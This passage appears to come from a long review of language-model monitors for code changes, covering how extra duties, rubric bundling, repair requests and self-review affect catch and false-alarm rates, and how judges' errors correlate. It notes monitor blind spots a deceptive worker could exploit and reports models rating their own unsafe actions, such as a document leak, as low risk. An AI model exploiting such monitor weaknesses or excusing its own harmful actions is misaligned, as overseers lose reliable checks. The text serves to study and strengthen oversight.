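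Having to obey a formatting rule also made the models less accurate on some tasks. On single school arithmetic problems, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9% when the rule was added, and the other two models lost 3 and 11 points. On multiple-choice questions all three lost between 6 and 10 points, and on trivia they lost almost nothing. Mittal highlights a larger fall in o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy, from 93% to 27%, but this compares a single problem without a rule to three chained problems with one. There is no score for three problems without a rule, and o4-mini did better with five problems (53.7%) than with three, so the 27% can't be an effect of load alone.

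The second task may come with many rules, since a labelling guide can easily contain dozens. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) measured how many rules GPT-4o mini could follow. Each rule required replacing one word with another in meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules. When the rules applied throughout the text, the limit fell to 18 or 19.

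Other experiments that Kutomanov reviews used more natural instructions. IFScale, a 2025 test, asked 20 models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500, and most errors on long lists were omissions. Another test gave five models rules that a program could check, and almost no answer obeyed every rule once there were 80. In a third test, models received ten instructions at once. An AI judge passed 66% of the answers as fully compliant, while a program passed 21%. An operator who has a model grade the combined monitor's work could therefore miss much of the decline in compliance.

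### Verdicts that influence each other

A monitor that labels a change gives several verdicts at once, perhaps whether to flag it, what kind of fault it has and how severe the fault is. Researchers who use models to grade chatbot answers against a rubric, a list of separate criteria, face the same situation. They can ask the model about each criterion in a separate call or about all of them in one call, which is cheaper.

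*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods. One test used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, with up to ten criteria per conversation. Qwen3-32B's verdicts under the two methods matched on every criterion for only 36% of conversations. Chance variation doesn't explain the differences, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same evaluation.

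The 36% sounds worse than it is. On individual criteria, the two methods agreed 88.7% of the time. If differences occur independently, the chance that nine criteria all match is

$$0.887^9 \approx 0.34$$

so a fairly small rate of change per verdict is enough to produce the headline figure. Short lists aren't immune either. On another test with just three scores from 1 to 5, close to what a labelling monitor would produce, Qwen3-32B gave identical scores on all three in 41% of cases.

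One cause is that each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so its analysis of one criterion becomes part of the context for the next. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged the two criteria separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when it judged them together.

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, so when two methods disagree, either may be right. Judging related criteria together can give a judge useful context. Qwen3-32B agreed with the reference, GPT-4.1, 83.0% of the time when it judged criteria singly and 81.5% when it judged them together. Qwen3-8B agreed more when it judged them together (77.3% against 72.9%), and Llama-3.1-8B agreed slightly more. Another reason for caution is that clarifying the wording of rubrics made a panel of AI judges agree more with each other,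 but not with people (*Agreement Without Alignment*, 2026).

The proposed remedy is extra training in which the model evaluates all the criteria together, and a slowly updated copy of it then reassesses each passage as if its criterion were the only one. Training moves the joint evaluation towards these separate ones. With this method, the share of fully matching cases for Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 59% on a set of science questions, but the share for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench stayed at 36%. The method would not correct a mistake that the model also makes when it judges a criterion alone.

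*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Judging criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of the two judges, Qwen2.5-3B, also more often accepted that an answer met a criterion when it didn't, which in a monitor would mean more misses. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

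The small judge's leniency increased most for criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. Asking for the verdict first in a combined prompt may therefore not protect it, because the model has already read its other tasks. Asking for the label in a separate message after the verdict avoids this.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also compared judges that gave a verdict before explaining it with judges that explained first. Verdict-first judges were the most accurate in five of eight settings, and their explanations usually matched their verdicts better. They were also more lenient, so an operator who changes the order should remeasure the catch rate.

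### Newer judges

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report the most reassuring results in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They tested judges from the autumn of 2026 against human labels. Each judge gave about 5,000 verdicts twice, once seeing one criterion at a time and once seeing the whole rubric. They also repeated a tenth of the whole-rubric requests unchanged to see how many verdicts would differ anyway.

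| Judge | Verdicts that change on a plain repeat | Verdicts that change between methods | Change in accuracy with the whole rubric | Cost with the whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14% | 23% | +1.5 points | about 45% lower |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% | 11% | +1.4 points | about 44% lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 22% | +0.3 points | about 18% lower |

Verdicts still influenced each other, since switching method changed more of them than repeating the same method did. But the changes went in both directions, and accuracy hardly changed. On HealthBench, accuracy changed by half a point or less for all three judges. The gains for Luna and Gemini depended on one set of learner essays. Without those essays, the changes were -0.5, -0.7 and +1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero.

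Some individual sets were exceptions. Luna lost 5.3 points on a set of long answers to everyday questions, and Gemini lost 4.5 on a set of assistant replies, but the evidence for each loss is weaker after accounting for the number of comparisons. The two main runs were also eight days apart, so changes to the models in between could have contributed to the differences.

For labelling, this is the best evidence that a current model can give several verdicts in one call without becoming noticeably less accurate. But it isn't precise enough for high stakes. Without the essays, the 95% interval for Luna's change in accuracy runs from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.8. If bad changes cost $10 per change on average, combining saves $0.20, and the extra false alarms cost $0.05, then a 1.5-point drop in the catch rate would cancel the remaining $0.15 saving. The catch rate can also fall without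 changing average accuracy, if fewer false alarms offset the extra misses.

### Old models and an untested comparison

Many of the larger losses come from models that no operator would now choose as a monitor. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the Llama models date from 2024, and the Qwen3 models, Gemma 3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 from 2025. Small models, such as those in CogLoadBench, are more relevant than their age suggests, because a trusted monitor is often weaker than the worker it checks. Still, an operator shouldn't expect a far more capable model to lose six points because a model with 8 billion parameters did.

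The evidence from newer models is mixed, and results depend partly on the task. Current judges handle several criteria at once well when the prompt names every criterion, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests. But in Rahman and colleagues' simulated houses, current agents still miss nearly all of what they should notice outside their main job. Monitoring falls between these cases because a monitor is told to look for harmful changes, but its instructions can't list every form the harm might take.

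None of these researchers measured how an extra duty affects the rate at which a current model catches faults planted in a stream of code changes. Also, nobody was trying to hide the hazards in their experiments. A worker that wanted a bad change to get through could put it where the monitor's other job gave it no reason to look.

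## Letting the monitor repair the work

Repair is a bigger duty than most of the side tasks in those experiments, and researchers have tested it directly on models that review code. "Review" can mean deciding whether a change is bad, saying why, or fixing it. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, describes a case in which Claude Haiku 5.5 did all three. The model rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It explained that a call with 35 and 21 leads to a call with 14 and 21, which repeats forever. It then moved the remainder from the first argument to the second, and the function correctly returned 7.

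A monitor can be good at recognizing faulty work but bad at identifying the fault. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), models reviewed hardware designs, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty ones but named the real fault in only 41%. A wrong edit can do more damage than a wrong explanation because it puts new code into the product.

### Asking for reasons and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how a model's verdict on a program changes when the model also has to explain the verdict and repair the program. They took over 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and showed five models one program at a time, without letting them run it. With one prompt, the models only had to say whether the program met the requirement. With a second, they also had to give reasons, and with a third, they had to give reasons and a corrected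 program if the answer was no.

Jin and Chen call the rejection of correct code a "false negative", because they count correct code as the positive class. For a monitor it is a false alarm, and accepting buggy code is a miss. These are the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks:

| Model | False alarms: verdict only | With reasons | With reasons and fix | Misses: verdict only | With reasons | With reasons and fix |
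|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

The extra duties made GPT-4o stricter. It caught all four of the buggy programs it had missed before, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. In a stream where 5 in 1,000 changes are bad, that would mean about 3,800 extra false alarms for each extra catch. The model answers only yes or no, so the operator can't reduce the false alarms by raising a threshold.

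Asking GPT-4o for reasons raised its false alarm rate by 32 points, and asking for a fix as well raised it by another 15. The models always gave their verdict before their reasons or fix, so the request for reasons was enough on its own to change the verdict.

The other models didn't all follow this pattern. Claude and Gemini became only moderately stricter. Mistral became more lenient when it had to give reasons, and missed twice as many buggy programs. When it also had to write a fix, it became stricter than before. On QuixBugs, a set of 40 classic algorithms, Llama rejected ten more correct programs and accepted one more buggy program with the full prompt than when it gave only a verdict.

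Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the false alarms by the reason the model gave. In nearly half, the reason was a flaw in the logic, often with no input that would show it. Another 14% relied on a made-up requirement. When GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, the verdict was nearly always a rejection and the explanation described the program as correct.

### Newer models and better labels

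In November 2026 Farrag checked the programs and then repeated the experiment with six newer models. The tests for the largest set, which supplied 533 of the 737 pairs, had never run because the code defined them without calling them. Those pairs came from only 91 distinct tasks, and some of the supposedly correct programs had bugs.

On the programs that survived this check, false alarms rose from 10.6% with a verdict alone to 14.0% with reasons and 16.0% with a fix as well. Misses stayed at about 1%. Farrag then examined the supposedly correct programs that the models had rejected and found that the models were often right. After reclassifying those programs, Farrag put the false-alarm rate at 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% for the full prompt. The true rates may be slightly higher, because Farrag searched mostly among rejected programs.

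The false-alarm rate still grew by roughly half, as in the original study, but from a much lower starting point. It rose less for stronger models. On the programs that passed the first check, it rose by 1.9 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and by 7.8 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. An operator who uses a small trusted model should therefore expect a larger increase than one who uses the best models.

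Suppose 5 in 1,000 changes are bad and each false alarm takes an engineer three minutes, as in the earlier example. At Farrag's corrected rates, asking the monitor for reasons and a fix adds 22 false alarms per 1,000 changes, or 66 minutes of work, and produces between four and five working fixes. Each fix has to save at least 14 minutes to be worth asking for. Many would save that much, but the margin isn't large, and asking for the fix only after the verdict might avoid some of the false alarms.

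A monitor can be too strict even without extra duties. Mahmud told 12 models to judge hardware designs without writing or repairing anything. They still rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while 11 of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

Mahmud also found that reasons can improve a verdict if the model writes them first. In three weaker models, moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Also telling these models to trace the logic step by step brought the total gain to between 11 and 16 points, but the same instruction didn't help when the verdict came first. In 15 answers, a model gave its verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. Accuracy changed little in models that already reason at length before answering.

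### What the fixes are worth

When the models in Farrag's replication correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time overall and 85.1% of the time on the two sets with the strongest tests. When they rejected a program labelled correct, 17.5% of their edits broke it or didn't run. That share rose to 28.9% after Farrag removed the programs that turned out to have real bugs.

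A monitor with these rates shouldn't put its edits straight into the product. Out of 1,000 changes, 5 of them bad, it would fix between four and five of the bad ones, but it would also edit about 59 good ones and break about 17 of those. The 28.9% breakage rate comes from only 121 edits, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 14%. Even then, the monitor would break about eight good changes. Ordinary tests would stop some of the broken edits, particularly those that don't run.

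Jin and Chen propose a check that uses a model's fix as evidence of whether the model was right to reject a program. The check runs both the original program and the fix on the available tests and on extra inputs that another model generates.

| Original | Fix | What the check does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Overturns the rejection, because the fix was unnecessary |
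| Passes | Fails | Overturns the rejection, because the fix made things worse |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Asks the model to judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests as guidance |

Across the five models, this cut false alarms on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. It also let a few buggy programs through, and GPT-4o's misses rose from zero to 1.8%. The check used the benchmark's own tests, and a company rarely has tests that good for a newly written feature.

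With newer models, Farrag found a smaller benefit. The check removed 62 of 195 false alarms and raised misses from 0.8% to 1.2%. It worked about as well with only the examples printed in the task as with hidden tests. In 82 cases, the check kept the rejection because the original program and the fix gave different outputs on some input. Farrag examined these cases and found that the requirement supported the fix in 57 and the original in 2, so most of these "false alarms" involved real bugs. Such an input also gives an engineer a specific case to examine.

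An agent that can run code may test its own fix instead of the program it was asked to review. Farrag gave the full prompt to OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, for 300 HumanEval programs. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of them it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the program as submitted once. It missed no buggy programs, but it rejected 18% of the correct ones. Farrag didn't test the agent with a verdict-only prompt, so it isn't certain that the repair duty caused this. Still, running only the fix gives a monitor little evidence about the worker's change.

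### When the reviewer has to rewrite

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured only the final program and left out the verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 wrote a solution to each of 116 medium and hard programming contest problems. In four of the six arrangements, one of the two models then reviewed the draft. The reviewer couldn't run any code and had to return a complete program, either the unchanged draft or a corrected version.

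| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | | | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
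| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |

The better of the two mixed pairings had Claude revise GPT-5.5's drafts. But Claude alone solved two more problems, at about half the cost and 26 seconds sooner. Having Claude review its own drafts raised the cost by 72% and did not change the number of problems solved.

In the harmful reviews that Xiang and colleagues read, the reviewer often replaced a sound design with a new one. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced a working solution built on a sorted list with one that used a different data structure and failed the hidden tests. Helpful reviews tended to keep the draft's structure and correct one flaw. Some repairs were trivial, and one of Claude's 26 only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program.

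Whether revising every draft helps depends on how many drafts are bad to begin with. If a share $q$ of drafts is bad, and the reviewer repairs a share $g$ of the bad ones and breaks a share $h$ of the good ones, revision helps when

$$qg > (1-q)h$$

When GPT-5.5 revised Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 of the 10 that had failed and broke 13 of the 106 good ones. At those rates, it would repair more drafts than it broke only if more than 29% had failed, and fewer than 9% had. When Claude revised GPT-5.5's drafts, it repaired 26 of the 33 that had failed and broke 5 of the 83 good ones. At those rates, revision helps if more than 7% of the drafts have failed, and 28% had.

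If 5 in every 1,000 changes are bad, even Claude would repair about four and break about sixty by revising all 1,000. Routine changes are probably harder to break than contest solutions, but the breakage rate would have to fall from 6% to below 0.4% before revising every change repaired more than it broke. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the reviewer first decide whether to intervene at all, and keep the draft's structure when in doubt.

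### A monitor weaker than the worker

A trusted monitor is often in the same position as GPT-5.5 when it reviewed Claude. The worker makes few mistakes, the monitor can repair only some of them, and each unnecessary edit may make good code worse. This suggests a weaker monitor should flag problems and explain them but leave the rewriting to the worker. However, the evidence comes from one pair of models, which operators have since replaced. GPT-5.5's damage to Claude's drafts was only just statistically significant, and the difference between the two mixed pairings was not significant.

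Judging a stronger model's work may be easier than improving it. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six older or smaller models review patches by GPT-5.4. About two-thirds of the patches were defective. Most of the defects were omissions, which are hard to see because a patch shows only what the worker changed. Reviewers given a list of the requirements and of what might be missing caught more defects but also rejected more good patches. Larger models were not consistently better reviewers.

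Official test results helped much more: five of the six reviewers made fewer errors of both kinds, and two judged all 122 patches in the main test correctly. But the same tests determined which patches counted as defective, so a reviewer could judge every patch correctly just by trusting the results. When Guo and colleagues replaced the official tests with automatic error checks and model-written tests, the system caught 76% of the defects but also rejected 66% of the good patches. Reliable tests would greatly help a weak monitor, so effort may be better spent on writing them than on repairs.

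### Mistakes that the worker missed

Judging is often harder than it was for the small programs in Farrag's study. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces *BOBA-Bench*, a set of 280 chains of 20 programming requests collected from the histories of 140 open-source projects. A coding agent works through each chain, building on its own earlier code. Hidden tests check its work on every request, but the agent doesn't see the results.

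Cuadron and Gupta then took 1,090 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct one by the same model for the same request. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed all 2,180 without being told which model wrote each one. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, and only had to accept or reject each implementation. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

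The seven lenient reviewers accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three strict ones rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones, but their strictness did little to help them tell wrong implementations from correct ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong implementations and 58% of the correct ones, so its verdict was almost useless for judging whether the code was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, rejecting 8% of the correct implementations, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong ones.

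These mistakes were harder to find partly because their authors had already missed them, usually despite testing the code before submitting it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports similar leniency with 90 patches to Django, a framework for building websites. The wrong patches had passed the usual tests and failed only under stricter checks. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted between 51% and 78% of these wrong patches, depending on how much effort it used, though it had missed only 3.5% of Mahmud's faulty hardware designs. A monitor's error rates on small, obvious bugs are therefore a poor guide to its performance on a real stream of work.

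The label "wrong" is also less certain here. For 32 of the 55 Django patches labeled wrong, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked, so accepting them may have been reasonable. In *BOBA-Bench*, models wrote the instructions from hidden tests and other models checked them, but no person has reviewed them yet.

More effort on judging did help. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 11 more of the 55 wrong Django patches than at low effort, with no extra false alarms, for about 5 cents more per review. In the earlier cost example, the model's share of a repair also cost 5 cents. Much of the gain from higher effort came on patches with disputed tests, so Shen and colleagues' figures may overstate the benefit. Even so, an operator should try paying for closer checking before paying for repairs.

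### Sending the work back

A monitor can also reject a change and let the worker repair it. Cuadron and Gupta tested a minimal version of this. After each failed request, the agent received a message that verification had failed and got one chance to fix its work. The average share of chains it completed rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. But the share of chains in which the agent broke a previously passing test also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

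Starting again without the message didn't help, so the information mattered more than the second attempt. In two models studied further, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the bare message. A monitor that shouldn't edit the code can therefore still help by accurately explaining why it failed. But these messages came from hidden tests, and a model monitor would miss many of the mistakes the tests caught.

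Occasional false alarms did little harm in this setting. Cuadron and Gupta rejected some correct work at random, and in about 98% of cases the work still worked after the agent's needless repair. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them lost most of the gain.

False accusations can do much more harm when the worker has no way to test them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers blamed agents' correct, finished work for later failures, and the agents had no access to the facts that would have settled the matter. Across 14 recent models, the agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs. Where possible, a monitor that sends work back should include a failing test or an input the worker can try, not only an opinion.

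The mistakes in all these studies were honest, so the results are direct evidence about usefulness but only indirect evidence about safety. If a worker is deliberately hiding something harmful, returning the change with a reason gives it another attempt and a hint about what the monitor noticed. If the monitor edits the code itself, it avoids this and might remove the harm, even if it makes the code worse in other ways. But the monitor would then be approving code it had partly written, and models tend to be lenient towards their own work.

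## When the monitor judges work it wrote itself

When a monitor repairs the worker's change, its first verdict doesn't cover the repaired version. If the monitor then reviews that version, it is judging its own edit, or entirely its own work if it replaced the whole change.

This matters because repairs can be much riskier than the rest of the stream. Even the fixes in Farrag's experiment failed their tests far more often than 5 times in 1,000. Yet repairs get the least independent check in a combined role.

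### The same action in three positions

Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model's rating of an action depends on where the action appears in the conversation. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrote patches or used tools, then rated the result from 0 to 10. In the fresh-context version, the action appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the same-turn version, the model acted and rated the action in one answer. In the previous-turn version, the model acted, and the user then asked for a rating.

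For one set of patches, the projects' own tests showed which were correct. The researchers used those results to compute the ratings' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For GPT-5's patches, the AUROC fell from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same turn.

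These drops are larger than they look. If the ratings of passing and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with false-alarm rate $f$ has a catch rate of

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Real ratings are less tidy, so the catch rates below are rough estimates.

| Where the patch appears | AUROC | Catch rate at 1% false alarms | Catch rate at 5% false alarms |
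|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 83% | 95% |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 37% | 63% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 28% | 54% |

Moving the threshold can't correct this, because the models raised their ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones.

Monitors also judged the safety of their own work more leniently. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the patch was presented as its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction, with the higher risk rating going to the model's own action, were five to ten times rarer.

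### What makes the bias appear

Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In a fresh context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself as the author, named another model or gave no author. The patch's position in the conversation mattered far more. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't reliably help.

Tests on fixed examples mostly missed the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented them as Claude's own. An operator who tests a monitor on stored patches it didn't write could measure an AUROC of 0.99 and deploy a monitor whose AUROC is closer to 0.89. These two figures come from different judges, but across all pairs of models, the inflation was also largest where a model rated its own patches.

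The bias isn't universal. On a set of fixed essays, seven of the ten models became stricter on average when an essay was presented as their own. The tasks were also short, and operators have since replaced most of these models.

More recent evidence suggests leaving out authorship labels anyway. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rate sets of story ingredients. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had chosen it. That is about 7% of the scale's range, while Khullar and colleagues' half point is 5% of theirs, so the two results may differ less than they seem. When the models rated research proposals, the same label raised overall scores by 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility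 scores. None of these ratings can be checked against a right answer, so the effect may be smaller for code, which can often be tested.

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action and its transcript into a new context. Asking a follow-up question in the existing conversation takes less compute because that conversation is already cached, but only repaired changes need a fresh reading, so the average saving per change is tiny.

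### Three causes of leniency

A fresh context removes only one reason a model may judge its own work leniently. Here, a "family" means models from one developer that share much of their design and training.

| Cause | Fresh context, same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency towards its own turn | Removes it | Removes it |
| Preference for familiar style | Leaves it | Reduces it, especially if the model is from another family |
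| Blind spots shared between copies | Leaves most of them | Removes some, but many can survive |

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolated the first cause by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then letting the model continue. It tested 14 open models without built-in reasoning. For every 100 errors they corrected in the user's message, they corrected only about 36 in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of this gap, so the models usually had the knowledge to correct their errors. Tsui attributes the gap to ordinary training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself.

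The gap appeared even though the models hadn't made these errors themselves, whereas in Khullar and colleagues' study the bias mostly didn't show up with fixed examples. One likely reason for the difference is that Tsui's models were continuing an answer rather than rating it.

### Familiar style

Many early papers reported that model judges prefer their own answers, but a strong model may prefer its answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by comparing the scores a model gives its own answers with reference judgements of quality. It names writing style and the judge's training data as two influences on the remaining bias.

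Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) also noted, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, that a model that gets a question wrong may be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. So they compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's equally wrong answer to the same question. Only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the older methods remained, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

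Some bias remained, particularly in larger models. When Qwen2.5-72B had got a programming problem wrong, it gave its own program a 26% chance of being the better one, about 10 points more than it gave other models' failing programs. Asking judges to reason step by step reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others. Most of these judges were older open models.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied style in *Who Judges Matters* without letting any model judge its own answers. Judges from four open model families chose between pairs of answers. The judge from each family favored that family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Controlling for human preferences didn't reduce this gap.

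Judges may favor answers from their own model family largely because the text is more familiar to them. On average, a judge assigned each token of an answer from its own family about twice the probability it assigned to a token from another family. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured family effect by 61%, though the researchers warn that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the effect. Answer order was a bigger problem, since swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of pairs.

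Chae and colleagues' blind test fits the idea that wording matters. The models chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so every judge saw the same ready-made sentences. After controlling for quality and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the researchers found no overall self-preference. But they read this as evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference, because each model's choices still had a recognisable pattern.

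### Shared blind spots

Even without a preference for its own style, a model that wrote a bug because it misunderstood something will probably misunderstand the same thing when it reviews the code. Controlling for difficulty can't fully remove this effect, because a bug may be hard for its author to see and easy for everyone else.

This may be part of what Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked 12 models whether programs would pass particular tests, showing each program in a new prompt, and ran the tests to get the right answers. For programs that failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say that its own passed as to say that an unrelated model's did. The ratio was about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two other models showed no sign of self-preference.

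GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failing code. It judged 97% of all tests correctly. Models that program better also make subtler mistakes, so Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and fell to zero in the easiest. The code wasn't shown in GPT-5's own turn of the conversation, so leniency towards its own turn can't explain the high ratios.

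Tsui also found that a fresh context did little to help models catch natural mistakes. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them.

A model also seems to find much the same faults when it reviews in a fresh context. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares the lists of findings from repeated reviews. Reviews by one model in its original session and in a fresh one shared 60% of their findings, about as much as two sessions of the same kind. Two sessions of one model shared 52% to 62% on average, and sessions of different models shared 37% to 46%, though different models may also share fewer findings because one reports more than the other.

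In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 15 open models 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, and letting copies of a model debate left their shared error unchanged.

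For a monitor and a second checker, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of faulty repairs that each misses, and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of its faulty repairs. The miss rates below are invented. The correlation for the copy is rounded from the estimation questions, and those for other models come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests on true and false statements.

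| Second checker | Its own miss rate | Correlation | Faulty repairs that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| Copy of the monitor | 20% | 0.90 | 18.4% |
| Another model in the family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Model from another family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| More accurate model in the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

As a monitor, a copy of the model that wrote the work catches almost no errors that the model would miss itself. A monitor from a different model family helps a little, but a more accurate one from the same family helps more. In Gorbett and colleagues' main comparison, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, the pairs from different families did slightly worse.

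Good models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a monitor and a second checker with better models may therefore make each one more accurate but their mistakes less independent.

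Adding more judges runs into the same limit. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven families, which makes them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced less than one such item. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset.

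*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where judges labelled product data, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Changing families helped more here than Gorbett and colleagues found, and this panel did outperform each of its members. Changing families is worth trying, but the operator has to measure the benefit on its own work.

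An operator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a statement and its opposite in separate prompts. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, the answers look consistent and the check misses the error. In their tests on written answers, the check exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset.

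### Does the author know the work best?

A defender of self-review can reply that the author knows what the request meant, which approaches failed and which parts of the code are shaky. A separate monitor has to work all this out and may miss a fault that is obvious to the author.

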